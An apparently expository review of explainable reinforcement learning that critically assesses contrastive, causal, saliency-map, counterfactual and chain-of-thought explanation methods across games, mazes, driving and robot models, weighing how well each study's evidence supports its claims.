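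Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations, and they picked the one in each pair that helped them more. They tended to prefer explanations of the agent's whole strategy to those of a single action, and they favoured explanations with plenty of information. The task took place in a simple grid where the best next move was usually obvious, which may be why people found explanations of single actions less helpful. The survey recorded only preferences, so it can't show whether anyone understood the agent better.

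A foil can also come from a different agent. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gajcin, Nair and colleagues, 2021) compares a cautious driving policy with one that prefers speed. Two policies may disagree because one of them drives badly, so the method keeps only disagreements where both are confident and assign the situation about the same value. After each policy follows its own choice for a fixed number of steps, the values they assign to their resulting situations must also be about equal. The method then reports which conditions each policy prefers to end up in. This would help someone choose between two cars, but it describes a general tendency rather than the reason for a particular lane change.

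### A causal graph of the game

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) aim to explain both what follows an action and how the action leads to a reward. Their action influence model is a graph of variables connected by arrows, and each arrow belongs to an action. In their version of the strategy game StarCraft II, the agent has four actions and the graph has nine variables. Building a supply depot changes the number of depots, and a chain of arrows leads from that variable to the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed. They estimate the size of the effect along each arrow with a regression on the agent's recorded play.

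Suppose a user asks why the agent built a supply depot rather than barracks. The method follows the chain from the depot to the rewards. It then works out the conditions under which, according to the model, barracks would have been the better choice, and reports how they differ from the actual situation. In Madumal and colleagues' example, the agent has one depot, and the conditions for choosing barracks include having three. The resulting explanation is that a depot is "more desirable" because the agent needs more depots to destroy more units and buildings.

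The word "desirable" goes beyond the evidence. People have to draw the graph by hand, a weakness Madumal and colleagues acknowledge, and only the sizes of the effects come from data. The graph describes the effects of actions in the game, so an agent that built depots on a fixed timetable would get much the same explanation. The explanation is causal in that it traces what building a depot does, but it doesn't show that the policy compared depots with barracks or even responded to the number of depots. A direct test would be to give the agent three depots and see whether it builds barracks.

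The researchers checked how well the model predicts the agent's next action. With the simplest regression, the model was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II but only 56.9% of the time for a simulated walking robot, whose continuous movements it handles poorly. The predictions assume that the agent is trying to play optimally.

The human study used the same kind of measure. Madumal and colleagues divided 120 people evenly among four groups and showed them clips of the StarCraft II agent. Three groups could ask why the agent had or hadn't taken an action. Everyone then predicted its next action in eight new clips, scoring 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one.

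| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal, abstract version | 10.90 |
| Causal, detailed version | 10.20 |
| Variables the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Only the abstract version did significantly better than the two non-causal conditions. Answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 8 points, so people without explanations had learned very little from the clips. The explanations had no significant effect on trust. Madumal and colleagues suggest that their agent may not be a trustworthy StarCraft player.

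A description of the game helped people predict the policy, probably because training had made the agent reasonably good, and a good player tends to do what works. The same explanations would probably help much less with an agent that had learned the wrong goal.

Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, remove the need to draw the graph. They use statistical tests on recorded play to determine which variables affect which, then use the resulting model both to train the agent and to explain it. They argue that this makes explanations more faithful to the agent's intention. The argument has some merit, because the agent also learned from any mistakes in the model. But the trained policy is still a separate function, and it can learn a shortcut from a model just as the CoinRun agent did from real levels. Yu and colleagues' treatment of a foil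 also resembles a Q-value, since the simulated agent takes the alternative action once and then follows its own policy.

### The future behind a Q-value

Yau and colleagues tried to recover the expected future that an agent's Q-values were based on. In their two-path example, going up twice or down twice earns 2, while changing direction earns 1, so both first moves have a Q-value of 2. They proved that post hoc interpretation is impossible where several optimal policies exist.

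The proof establishes less than this. It considers somebody who has only a single value estimate, the number 2. Somebody who has the whole table of Q-values and knows where each move leads can simply look up the next entries:

| First move | Q-value of going up next | Q-value of going down next |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 | 1 |
| Down | 1 | 2 |

If the agent goes up, it will go up again, and if it goes down, it will go down again. That answers the contrastive question of which futures to expect from each action, which Yau and colleagues call impossible to answer. Only the agent's first move is left open, and that depends on its rule for breaking ties. Later ties would leave several possible futures, but running the agent would settle those ties too.

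What the finished table really lacks is a record of the experiences that produced it. Yau and colleagues preserve a summary of them in a belief map, H, which the agent's developers train alongside the Q-values. For each state and action, the map holds the expected number of later visits to every state-action pair, with later visits counting for less. Its update copies the one for Q-values. Where Q-learning adds the reward for the current step, the belief map adds one visit:

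Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γQ(s′,a*) − Q(s,a)]

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α[1_(s,a) + γH(s′,a*) − H(s,a)]

Here α is the learning rate, a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state s′, and 1_(s,a) is a map with 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else.

The two should agree. If R lists the reward for each state-action pair, multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results should give the Q-value:

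H(s,a) · R = Q(s,a)

For example, suppose the agent can reach the key in two actions by going left or three by going right, the action that reaches it earns a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9.

| Step | Expected visits after turning left | Expected visits after turning right | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left at the junction | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Go forward to the key from the left | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Turn right at the junction | 0 | 1 | 0 |
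| Go forward along the right corridor | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Go forward to the key from the right | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |

The sums, 0.9 for left and 0.81 for right, are the Q-values. Subtracting one column from the other gives a contrastive explanation, which shows the places the robot expects to visit only after a left turn and those it expects to visit only after a right turn.

Yau and colleagues prove that the equality holds throughout training if both tables start at zero. But the equality alone is weak evidence that the map is right. Three of the five steps in the example have a reward of 0, so their visit counts could be any numbers and the sums would still be 0.9 and 0.81. The better reason to trust the map is that it was trained on the same experiences as the Q-values, with the same choice of next action.

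In a blackjack experiment, the researchers trained one agent well and another on a small, fixed set of recorded play. The second agent stopped drawing cards too early because, as its belief map showed, it had learned to expect to go bust more often than the well-trained agent did. Watching simulated games with a real deck would not reveal this false expectation, because those games would show the real risk of going bust.

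This is the strongest argument for recording information during training, but the explanation doesn't strictly have to be made then. Someone who had kept the recorded play and the finished Q-values could run the belief-map update on them afterwards, so the information isn't lost until the training data is.

The method also produced contrasts in Taxi, a game in which a car collects a passenger and drives to a destination. In one state, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two equally good routes, so only the tie-break determined the choice. In another, the second-best action would have left the car stuck where it was, which is a good reason not to take it.

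The guarantee does not hold for neural networks, because they start from random values instead of zeros. A separate network has to learn the belief map, and Yau and colleagues warn that it could attribute the wrong intention to the agent. They also consider the method best suited to small problems whose states people can easily picture.

### When a contrast helps the reader

Contrastive texts aren't necessarily easy to use, even if people ask contrastive questions by nature, as Miller claims. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared two ways of describing a whole policy in a maze. A complete explanation was a decision tree that gave the agent's action in every state. A contrastive one gave the agent's action only where it differed from the action of a player called Alice, and otherwise the instruction was to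 do the same as Alice. Participants had memorised her simple rule, which was to go up in one half of the maze and down in the other, and to stay put if blocked.

Participants used both kinds of tree to predict the agent's moves. They were significantly faster with the complete tree when both trees were large or when the complete tree was smaller. They also rated small complete trees as easier. When the contrastive tree was smaller, there was no significant difference. The contrastive tree never did significantly better on any measure, and accuracy didn't differ significantly in any condition.

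Narayanan and colleagues think the effort of keeping Alice's rule in mind may have cancelled out the benefit of a shorter text. They excluded 36 of the 87 respondents for failing the practice questions, so the results apply to people who can read decision trees fairly comfortably. The contrastive version might work better for trees too large to fit on a screen.

The study is weak evidence against contrastive answers to "why left rather than right?" Its policies were randomly generated rules with no rewards behind them, so there were no reasons to report, and the trees described only what the agent did. The reader also had to learn a foil chosen by somebody else, whereas someone puzzled by a left turn already has the right turn in mind. The result is a reason for caution about choosing a foil for the user, particularly an unfamiliar one.

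### Asking a simulator "what if?"

Recent systems generate alternatives on request. For some agents, comparing the chosen action with an alternative is very close to how the decision was made. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) explains a program that schedules nurses' shifts by searching for the timetable with the fewest penalty points. Leaving a shift short of staff adds 5 points plus one for each missing nurse, and ignoring a nurse's preference adds 3. When a user asks about an assignment, the system builds a schedule without it and reports the penalties that schedule would incur.

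A nurse called Zelda prefers day shifts, so moving her to nights would add a 3-point penalty. The scheduler is designed to avoid such penalties, so the penalty is a good explanation of why she works days. Her colleague Howard has no preferences. If changing one of his shifts leaves the schedule's total penalty the same, there was no reason for the program to choose the original schedule over the changed one, and an honest explanation would have to include that fact.

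Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, let a language model use a simulator to investigate a driving policy, which has no short list of rules to consult. Their system, AXIS, gives the model a description of the road, what the car observed, and the user's question. The model can then add a vehicle, remove one, change what one does, or look up what one was doing at a given moment. The simulator runs the altered scene and returns the resulting movements and the car's rewards by type. The model drafts an explanation and sends another query, repeating this until it has enough information or runs out of rounds.

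Removing a possible cause and forcing a different action test different causal claims. Suppose a car slows at a junction as a van approaches. Rerunning the scene without the van shows whether the policy was responding to it. Forcing the car to keep its speed shows what would have happened, perhaps a sharp swerve or a quicker journey, but it isn't evidence about what the policy reacts to. Those consequences include other drivers' reactions in the simulator, which the car's policy may have predicted wrongly or not at all.

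Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios. Compared with the baselines, AXIS raised the perceived correctness of explanations by at least 7.7% for every model. It also raised the accuracy of predictions about the car's goal by 23% for four of the models. Predictions of the car's next action improved or stayed about the same.

The correctness scores are hard to rely on because an external language model did the judging, and the language-model judge in Vineis and colleagues' study was far more lenient than human raters. The goal predictions are firmer evidence because the researchers could check them against the cars' actual goals.

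AXIS needs a simulator in which it can override the vehicles' policies, so the method would be much harder to use on an agent acting on the open internet. The results also depend on which queries the language model generates. If none of them removes the van, the results won't show whether the car was slowing for the van or would have slowed at that junction anyway.

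## Which features of the environment mattered

"It slowed because a van was coming" and "it turned because the door was open" are claims about the policy's inputs, so an experimenter can check them by changing only the van or the door. For example, a simulator can remove the van and rerun the scene to see whether the car still slows.

### Measuring a feature's effect

Let s be the state in which the agent acted, and s′ the same state with one feature set to another value, such as a closed door instead of an open one. The feature's effect on an action a is the change in that action's probability:

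Effect on a = π(a|s′,g) − π(a|s,g)

Half the sum of the absolute changes gives a single figure for all the actions together:

D = ½ Σ |π(a|s′,g) − π(a|s,g)|

Suppose that with the left corridor's door open, a robot turns left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. With the door closed, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. Closing the door then has an effect of −0.7 on the left turn, and D is 0.7.

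These figures hold for one state, one goal and one pair of values. A half-open door might have no effect, and the door might matter only when the key is behind it.

An experimenter can close the door itself or edit the camera image so that the door looks closed. If the edited image is exactly what the camera would have shown, the policy's next action has the same probabilities either way, because the image is all the policy receives. A realistic edit is therefore enough to test what the policy responds to at that moment. The runs differ afterwards, since the robot can drive through a door that only looks closed, so the experimenter has to change the environment to find out where the robot would have ended up. Closing the real door could also darken the corridor, and the robot might be responding to the darkness.

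### Three ways "because the door was open" goes wrong

The door may always vary with another feature, as the key did with the lamp. Suppose a light comes on whenever the door is open, and the policy turns left when the light is on, whether or not the door is open. Of 1,000 recorded visits to the junction, 600 had the door open and the light on, and 400 had the door closed and the light off. A surrogate decision tree could split on either the door or the light and reproduce all 1,000 choices. Even if a faulty switch had broken this pattern in 10 of those visits, a tree that split on the door would still match 99% of the choices. A language model that turned this tree into words would wrongly give the door as the reason for turning left.

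Either feature may be enough alone, as in the earlier rule that sent the robot left for the key or the lamp. Here are the probabilities of turning left for a policy of this kind:

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Door open | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Door closed | 0.95 | 0.05 |

When the door is open and the light is on, changing either one alone has no effect, but changing both lowers the probability by 0.9. Testing every combination is easy with two features, but ten features with two values each have 1,024 combinations, so experimenters usually have to guess which features to change together.

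The altered scene may also be unlike anything in the policy's training data. Suppose the experimenter hides the open door behind a grey rectangle, and the probability of turning left falls from 0.9 to 0.3. With a closed door, which was common in training, the probability is 0.88. Whether the door was open therefore hardly mattered, and the grey rectangle caused most of the fall. Blank instructions cause the same problem in tests of robot policies.

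### How saliency maps became explanations

For several years, researchers mostly used saliency maps, pictures that highlight the influential parts of an input, to learn what a game-playing network responded to. One kind shows how sensitive the network's outputs are to a tiny change in each pixel. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) used another kind, made by blurring a small region of the screen and measuring how much the policy changes. Other methods mask whole objects or display the network's attention.

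Blurring part of the screen is an intervention on the agent's observation, so the resulting map contains causal information. It shows that the network responded to a region of the screen, but a person must decide what in that region mattered and why.

Greydanus and colleagues studied an agent that beat the built-in opponent at Pong more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. In the maps, though, the agent responded to very little except its own paddle as the ball approached, and almost entirely to the ball after the winning shot. The researchers concluded that it was instead exploiting the game's predictability. This may well be right, and one could test it by moving the ball slightly mid-sequence to see whether the agent adjusts.

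Tests of this sort were rare. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps. Forty of the claims gave a reason for the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experiment. One paper reported that an agent in a racing game "celebrates in advance" when it has nearly passed enough cars. Another explained that an agent shot at a diver because it had mistaken the diver for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could disprove such a claim.

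They proposed that every claim should name the highlighted objects, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the behaviour that results. An experimenter can then change the objects and check. They also distinguished three kinds of change:

- A distortion alters pixels but nothing in the game, as a blur does.
- A semantics-preserving change alters the game but keeps the relevant concept, such as moving a gap in a wall sideways so that it is still a gap.
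- A "fat-hand" change alters other things that matter as well, as when closing a door also darkens the corridor.

Their own tests used versions of two Atari games whose state they could edit directly, so the game itself drew the altered screen.

The first was Breakout, where a player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. Good players open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it. Saliency maps often highlight the area around the tunnel, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim there. Atrey and colleagues moved the whole pattern of bricks sideways. If the agent had recognised the tunnel as a tunnel, the highlight should have moved with it and stayed about as strong. Instead, the highlight grew weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well didn't restore the original highlighting.

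This undermines the map as evidence that the agent aims at tunnels, but the agent could still be doing so. Testing that would require moving the tunnel and measuring where the agent sends the ball.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps, or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, so the agent did respond to the score, as the map suggested. But the highlight on the score stayed close to its original pattern even when the agent played quite differently, so it couldn't show how the agent used the score.

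The third test checked whether Amidar's enemies grew brighter on the maps as they came near, which had looked like a sign that the agent was watching for danger. Over 1,000 frames of play, nearer enemies were not reliably brighter. With the maps that mask objects, one of the five enemies showed a modest correlation in the expected direction (0.275) and another showed a weaker one in the opposite direction (0.119). When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, all five correlations were close to zero. People watching the maps had inferred the pattern from the cases that fitted it.

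Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses, which researchers must then test with other methods. This is fair, although their experiments covered only one kind of agent on two games. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) cite a more basic problem in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. Earlier work had found that some saliency methods produced the same maps even after researchers randomised the network's parameters.

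### Pong and the opponent's paddle

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents that choose actions with a decision tree over named quantities, such as the distance between two objects. Their Pong agent chose where to move mainly from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball after a short delay, so the heights of the paddle and the ball have a correlation above 0.99. Delfosse and colleagues describe this shortcut as previously unknown, but *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested that agents trained against a ball-tracking opponent use its paddle as a further sign of where the ball is.

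The tree is this agent's actual policy, so reading it reliably shows what the agent uses. Ordinary networks trained on screen images can't be read this way. Saliency maps for those networks highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play. But when Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while leaving it in the game, the networks and the tree-based agent all dropped to about the level of random play. The explanation "It moved up because the ball was rising" would have fitted the maps, but a network that relied only on the ball would have kept returning it.

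Every training image had included an opponent, so the unfamiliar screen could account for some of the collapse. Delfosse and colleagues also used a version in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after returning the ball, and they cite results from both versions as evidence against the maps. The test with the invisible opponent shows that the networks needed to see the opponent's paddle, but they may also have relied on the ball, because a policy that needed both would have failed too.

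When the researchers left the opponent out of the tree-based agent's inputs, the resulting agent could play both the original game and the version with the invisible opponent, because the ball provided enough information.

### Cheese or corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for the relevant features both in the maze and inside the network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). They studied one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

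The choice arises at a decision square, where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner. Mini and colleagues recorded 5,239 runs through mazes with such a square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, the straight-line distance between them, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner. The agent was generally less likely to go for the cheese when these distances were longer.

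This suggests an explanation such as "it went to the corner because the cheese was far away", but "far" could mean many steps or a long way across the picture. The two measures have a correlation of 0.886. Leaving out either one lowers the model's accuracy by less than a percentage point, since the other largely replaces it. Mini and colleagues report that each distance's effect kept the same direction across random subsets of six distances. Yet in their tables, the straight-line distance to the cheese has a coefficient of +0.523 in a model with all six and −0.516 in the model with three. Given this change of sign, the recorded runs don't settle whether the agent is attracted to cheese that is close on the screen.

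Changing the maze gives better evidence. In one pair of mazes, Mini and colleagues lengthened the path to the cheese without changing either straight-line distance, and the agent became far less likely to go for the cheese. They are confident that the number of steps affects the choice, and they suspect that the straight-line distance does too. A perfect planner would ignore the straight-line distance, because the agent can't walk through walls.

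They then turned to the activations. About halfway through the network, a layer produces 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called channels, which correspond roughly to positions in the maze. By eye, the researchers picked out 11 channels with high values wherever the cheese was. To test whether these channels carry the cheese's location to the rest of the network, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze:

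| Source of the replaced activations | Mazes where the most likely action at the decision square changed |
|---|---|
| A maze with the cheese in a different place | 40% |
| A maze with the cheese in the same place | 11% |

The second figure is not zero, so the channels evidently carry a little information besides the cheese's location. But the location accounts for most of their effect.

One edit changed only one of the layer's 32,768 activations. Setting that activation, in one channel, to a high value often sent the agent past the real cheese to the corresponding part of the maze. The edit sometimes failed, particularly for places far from the route to the top-right corner, but the real cheese doesn't always attract the agent either.

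To compare edits, Mini and colleagues calculated how strongly the agent favoured each step on the way to a target square. Their score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct actions, so a long path isn't penalised for its length:

Score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13 × 13 mazes, editing the one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either, so the network probably also detects the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

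The researchers also took the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese in the maze, and subtracted it from the layer's activations. This substantially reduced cheese-seeking over 100 mazes, and often made the agent behave as if the cheese were absent. Adding the same difference had no effect. They computed a similar difference for the corner by comparing the original maze with one whose path reached further into the top right. Adding this difference drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to go there. If they had tried only subtraction, they might have concluded that the corner was irrelevant.

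"It went to the cheese because the cheese was close" is therefore a reasonable explanation of many runs, supported by changes to the maze and to the activations. The activation edits are less informative about why the agent ignores the cheese in other runs. Moving a high value to a new position in a channel changes where the network represents the cheese, and the agent then responds much as it would to real cheese there, including sometimes ignoring it.

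### The smallest change that alters the action

All these experiments began with a feature that somebody had thought to change. A counterfactual explanation searches for the feature instead. Olson and colleagues define a counterfactual state as one that differs as little as possible from the original but leads the agent to choose a different action, a′. If d measures the difference between two states, the search is for:

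s* = arg min d(s,s′), where the agent chooses a′ in s′

In the example with the door and the light, the smallest change that makes the robot turn right is to both close the door and switch off the light. A full search would find this pair of changes, but changing one feature at a time would miss it.

A small change to an image can be useless as an explanation, because changes to pixels that are too slight for people to see can still alter a network's output. Olson and colleagues therefore trained a second system to draw realistic game screens. One of its networks compresses a screen into a short code and is trained to leave out whatever would reveal the agent's action. Another network redraws the screen from this code and the agent's action probabilities. To make a counterfactual, the method adjusts the agent's internal representation until the alternative action a′ becomes more likely, then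 draws the corresponding screen.

In Olson and colleagues' example from Space Invaders, the agent moves left and shoots. In the counterfactual screen, one enemy is missing and the agent moves right. A natural reading is that it went left because of that enemy. Olson and colleagues found that people without machine learning expertise were better at identifying a flawed agent with counterfactual screens than with similar screens from the real game or with no explanation.

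Realism can make it harder to tell which feature mattered, though. The drawing network learns from the agent's ordinary play, so features that change together in play will tend to change together in its pictures. A realistic counterfactual for Pong would probably move both the ball and the opponent's paddle, and the viewer couldn't tell which of them the agent was following. Separating the two requires a screen that normal play would hardly ever produce.

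A state can also look similar to the present one but be impossible to reach from it, or take many moves to reach. The robot at the junction and a robot on the other side of a thin wall are close together in the picture but may be fifty moves apart. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gajcin and Dusparic argue that the usual definition of a counterfactual explanation, which comes from systems that make single decisions such as approving a loan, doesn't suit agents that act over many steps and have goals and plans.

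Their method, which Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) present in *RACCER*, looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one where the agent would choose a′. It gives each sequence a cost:

L = αR + βF + γS

R is the number of actions in the sequence, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. F is 1 minus the probability that the agent would take those actions itself, which the method estimates from the agent's Q-values. If a sequence has two actions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, F is 1 − (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.55. S is 1 minus the probability that the agent then chooses a′, which is uncertain because the environment may change along the way. If the agent chooses a′ at the end of 8 out of 10 simulated attempts, S is 0.2. The weights α, β and γ set how much R, F and S count. The method builds a tree of possible sequences and, of those that work, returns the one with the lowest weighted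 total.

The second term deals with explanations that may be true but misleading. Suppose an agent needs either a red key or a blue key to open a door, and a user asks why it isn't going to the door. "It would have gone if it had picked up the red key" may be true, but it is misleading if the agent always prefers the blue one. In two small grid games, Gajcin and Dusparic found that their explanations helped people understand and predict agents better than those of an earlier method that looked only for similar states.

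Reachability is useful to someone who wants to know what would have to happen before the agent acted differently. It is less useful for finding out which feature mattered, because a sequence of moves that changes the key also changes the agent's position, the time and perhaps the positions of other agents. Requiring it also excludes some of the best experiments, since no sequence of moves in Pong makes the opponent invisible.

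Work on counterfactuals for these agents is still fairly limited, according to *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025). That paper builds on a different definition, in which a counterfactual is an alternative series of actions with a better outcome. For a robot that took the long way round, such a counterfactual might show that turning right would have saved two steps, but not whether the robot turned left because of the door, the light or neither.

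## The reasoning an agent writes before it acts

Many current agents write out their reasoning, also called a chain of thought, before they act. At the junction, such a robot might write "The key is in the left corridor, so I should turn left" and then turn left. Because this text comes before the turn, it could be one of the causes of the turn, unlike a narrative that another model writes afterwards. But the order doesn't prove that the text had any effect. The network might have chosen the left turn from the camera image alone and still written a sentence that fit the choice.

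Some of the first agents built to put their reasoning into words played games. HEX-RL, a 2022 agent for text adventures from *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language*, kept a graph of facts about the game world and used an attention mechanism to identify the facts that most influenced its choice of action. People who didn't know the games rated its explanations well above those of other systems, which is evidence that the explanations were plausible. Thought Cloning, a 2023 method by Hu and Clune, trained a gridworld agent on demonstrations that paired actions with written thoughts, so it learned to write a thought and then act on it.

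### Part of the decision, or beside it

Let o be what the agent observes, z the text it writes and a its action. The policy of an agent that writes first has two stages:

π(z,a|o) = π(z|o) × π(a|z,o)

The agent generates the text from its observation, then chooses an action based on both the text and the observation. The observation can therefore affect the action both directly and through the text. If changing the text changes the action probabilities for a given observation, the text is a causal mediator, meaning that it passes on some of the observation's effect on the action. Otherwise, the text does not affect the action.

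An experimenter can tell these cases apart by changing the text while keeping the image the same. Suppose the robot turns left with probability 0.95 after writing that the key is on the left, and the experimenter changes "left" to "right" throughout the text. If the probability of a left turn falls to 0.05, the text determined the turn. If it stays at 0.95, the text had no effect. If it falls to 0.6, both the text and the image affected the turn, and the explanation "it turned left because it had reasoned that the key was there" is partly true.

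### A strict standard for driving models

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, define what it would take for the text to carry the whole decision. Their driving models write a description of the scene, then a justification for a manoeuvre, then a short command such as "keep lane" or "turn right". After that, the model outputs a path for the car. In a model that is mechanistically faithful, each stage depends only on the one before it:

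scene → description → justification → command → path

Overwriting a step then changes the path only through the steps that follow. If z_k is the step that the experimenter overwrites with z′, and z_K is the last step, the definition requires that

p(a | do(z_k = z′), o, earlier steps) = E[p(a|z_K)]

Here "do" marks an intervention, and the average is over the steps the model writes after z′. If someone changes the command from "keep lane" to "turn right", the car has to turn right, even if the camera image would have led it to keep its lane.

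The right-hand side of the equation doesn't contain o, so the path can depend on the image only through the words. A car that obeyed "turn right" but used its camera to follow the exact curve of the road would not meet the definition. Hardly any useful driving policy could meet it, because a two-word command can't describe a curve. The definition is best treated as an ideal, and the practical question is how much of the image's effect on the path goes through the text.

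Testing the definition requires interventions, which are impractical to build into training. Foutter and colleagues therefore use a substitute that needs only the finished text and path. They check five pairs for consistency in meaning: scene and description, description and justification, justification and command, command and path, and justification and path. The reasoning passes only if all five pairs are consistent.

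They give a short proof that a model must pass the check to be mechanistically faithful. A faithful model produces each stage from the previous one alone, so a perfect judge would find every pair consistent. This assumes that a step produced from another also agrees with it in meaning. Jacob and colleagues' executor, which learned to push blue on reading "push red", is a counterexample, so the proof holds only if the words keep their ordinary meanings.

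Passing is not sufficient to show that the text affected the path. A model could choose its path directly from the image and also write accurate, sensible text from the same image, and all five pairs would still be consistent.

### Better driving without better reasons

Foutter and colleagues first studied whether better driving comes with better reasoning text. They compared two versions of Alpamayo, a family of driving models. The first was trained on annotated demonstrations, and the second was then trained further with reinforcement learning. For 200 samples, an annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The second version improved most reliably in sideways accuracy when its text was better than the first's. But its path also improved when the texts were similar and neither fitted the scene, and when the first version's text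 was better.

The researchers call the link between text and driving inconclusive, and the study supports little more than that. A model's driving can improve without any change in its text if the model gets better at carrying out the same command.

They then trained a critic, called Pinocchio, to estimate whether each of the five pairs is consistent, and rewarded a driving model for consistent text as well as for an accurate path. On about 20,000 held-out scenarios from Germany, 61.4% of this model's outputs passed the whole check, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded for accuracy without the critic. The model trained with the critic had a path error about 4% larger. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied both the labels that trained the critic and the final scores, so some of the gain may come from learning to match Gemini's judgments. Those judgments had matched the majority of human annotators on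 87% to 95% of examples, but the examples predated the training with the critic.

In their last test, they had Gemini add hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and oncoming vehicles to 66 driving scenes, and judge whether the driving model's text and path were each an appropriate response. The last column of the table gives the share of cases in which the driving model also attributed its response to the hazard.

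| Model | Text responded | Path responded | Both, and for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the critic | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Rewarded for accuracy without the critic | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Rewarded for reasoning like an expert's | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

Foutter and colleagues report that the critic made their model 1.6 times as responsive as Alpamayo (7.6% against 4.6%). This amounts to about five scenes against three, so it is weak evidence for the critic. The first two columns are more informative because they imply that in at least nine scenes, the critic-trained car's path responded appropriately although its text did not. In those scenes, the hazard must have affected the path through something other than a sensible written reason. Conversely, in one scene the accuracy-trained model wrote that it should slow down and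 then sped up.

Editing a scene shows whether a model's written reasoning and its driving path respond to the same thing, but not whether one causes the other. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) therefore combines two tests. One removes an object the model has named as relevant to its action, and the other edits the reasoning while keeping the scene unchanged.

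### Plans that robots don't carry out

A text can steer a robot's action and still fail to explain it, because the robot may not manage to do what it has written. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a version of π0 that alternates between writing a plan and moving. On familiar tasks, one variant's written plans were always correct, and most of its failures came from movements that didn't carry out the plan. For example, after writing that it now needed to pick up the soup, the robot could grasp the cream cheese instead.

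This robot makes its error after it has turned the request into a correct next step in its own words, unlike an arm that ignores or misapplies its instruction. An observer who read the plan would know what the robot was supposed to do but would be wrong about what it was doing.

Wu and colleagues narrowed the gap without retraining the robot. For each plan, their method generates ten candidate movement sequences, simulates where each one leads, and uses GPT-4o to check whether the final image matches the plan. The robot carries out the first candidate that passes. Success on familiar tasks rose to between 94% and 97%, and success on new combinations of known tasks was up to 15% higher than with earlier methods. The method makes the text a cause of the action by design, since different candidates would pass if the plan were different.

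Another remedy is to train the policy so that its actions match its written reasoning. In *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), Zhang, Xia and colleagues have a robot write its planned movement and where its gripper should end up, then reward movements that match the text. The average difference between the written and actual change of position fell from 0.40 to 0.17 cm, and the share of cases in which the gripper did what the text specified rose from 69.8% to 91.8%.

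### Cutting, removing and replacing the text

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, measured how much a robot's action depends on its text by stopping the text early. Their robot writes a fixed series of steps, including a plan, a subtask, a direction of movement and a list of visible objects. They forced it to act after only the first i steps and compared that action, A_i, with the action A that followed the full text:

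AF_i = ‖A_i − A‖₁

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two movements' components. A large distance indicates that the missing steps would have changed the action.

The distance was notably small when the robot wrote nothing at all. Duan and colleagues think this is because they started from OpenVLA, a model that had learned to act without reasoning text. Oddly, leaving out the whole text changed the action less than leaving out part of it. Half-finished text was unfamiliar to the robot, which may explain some of the larger distances.

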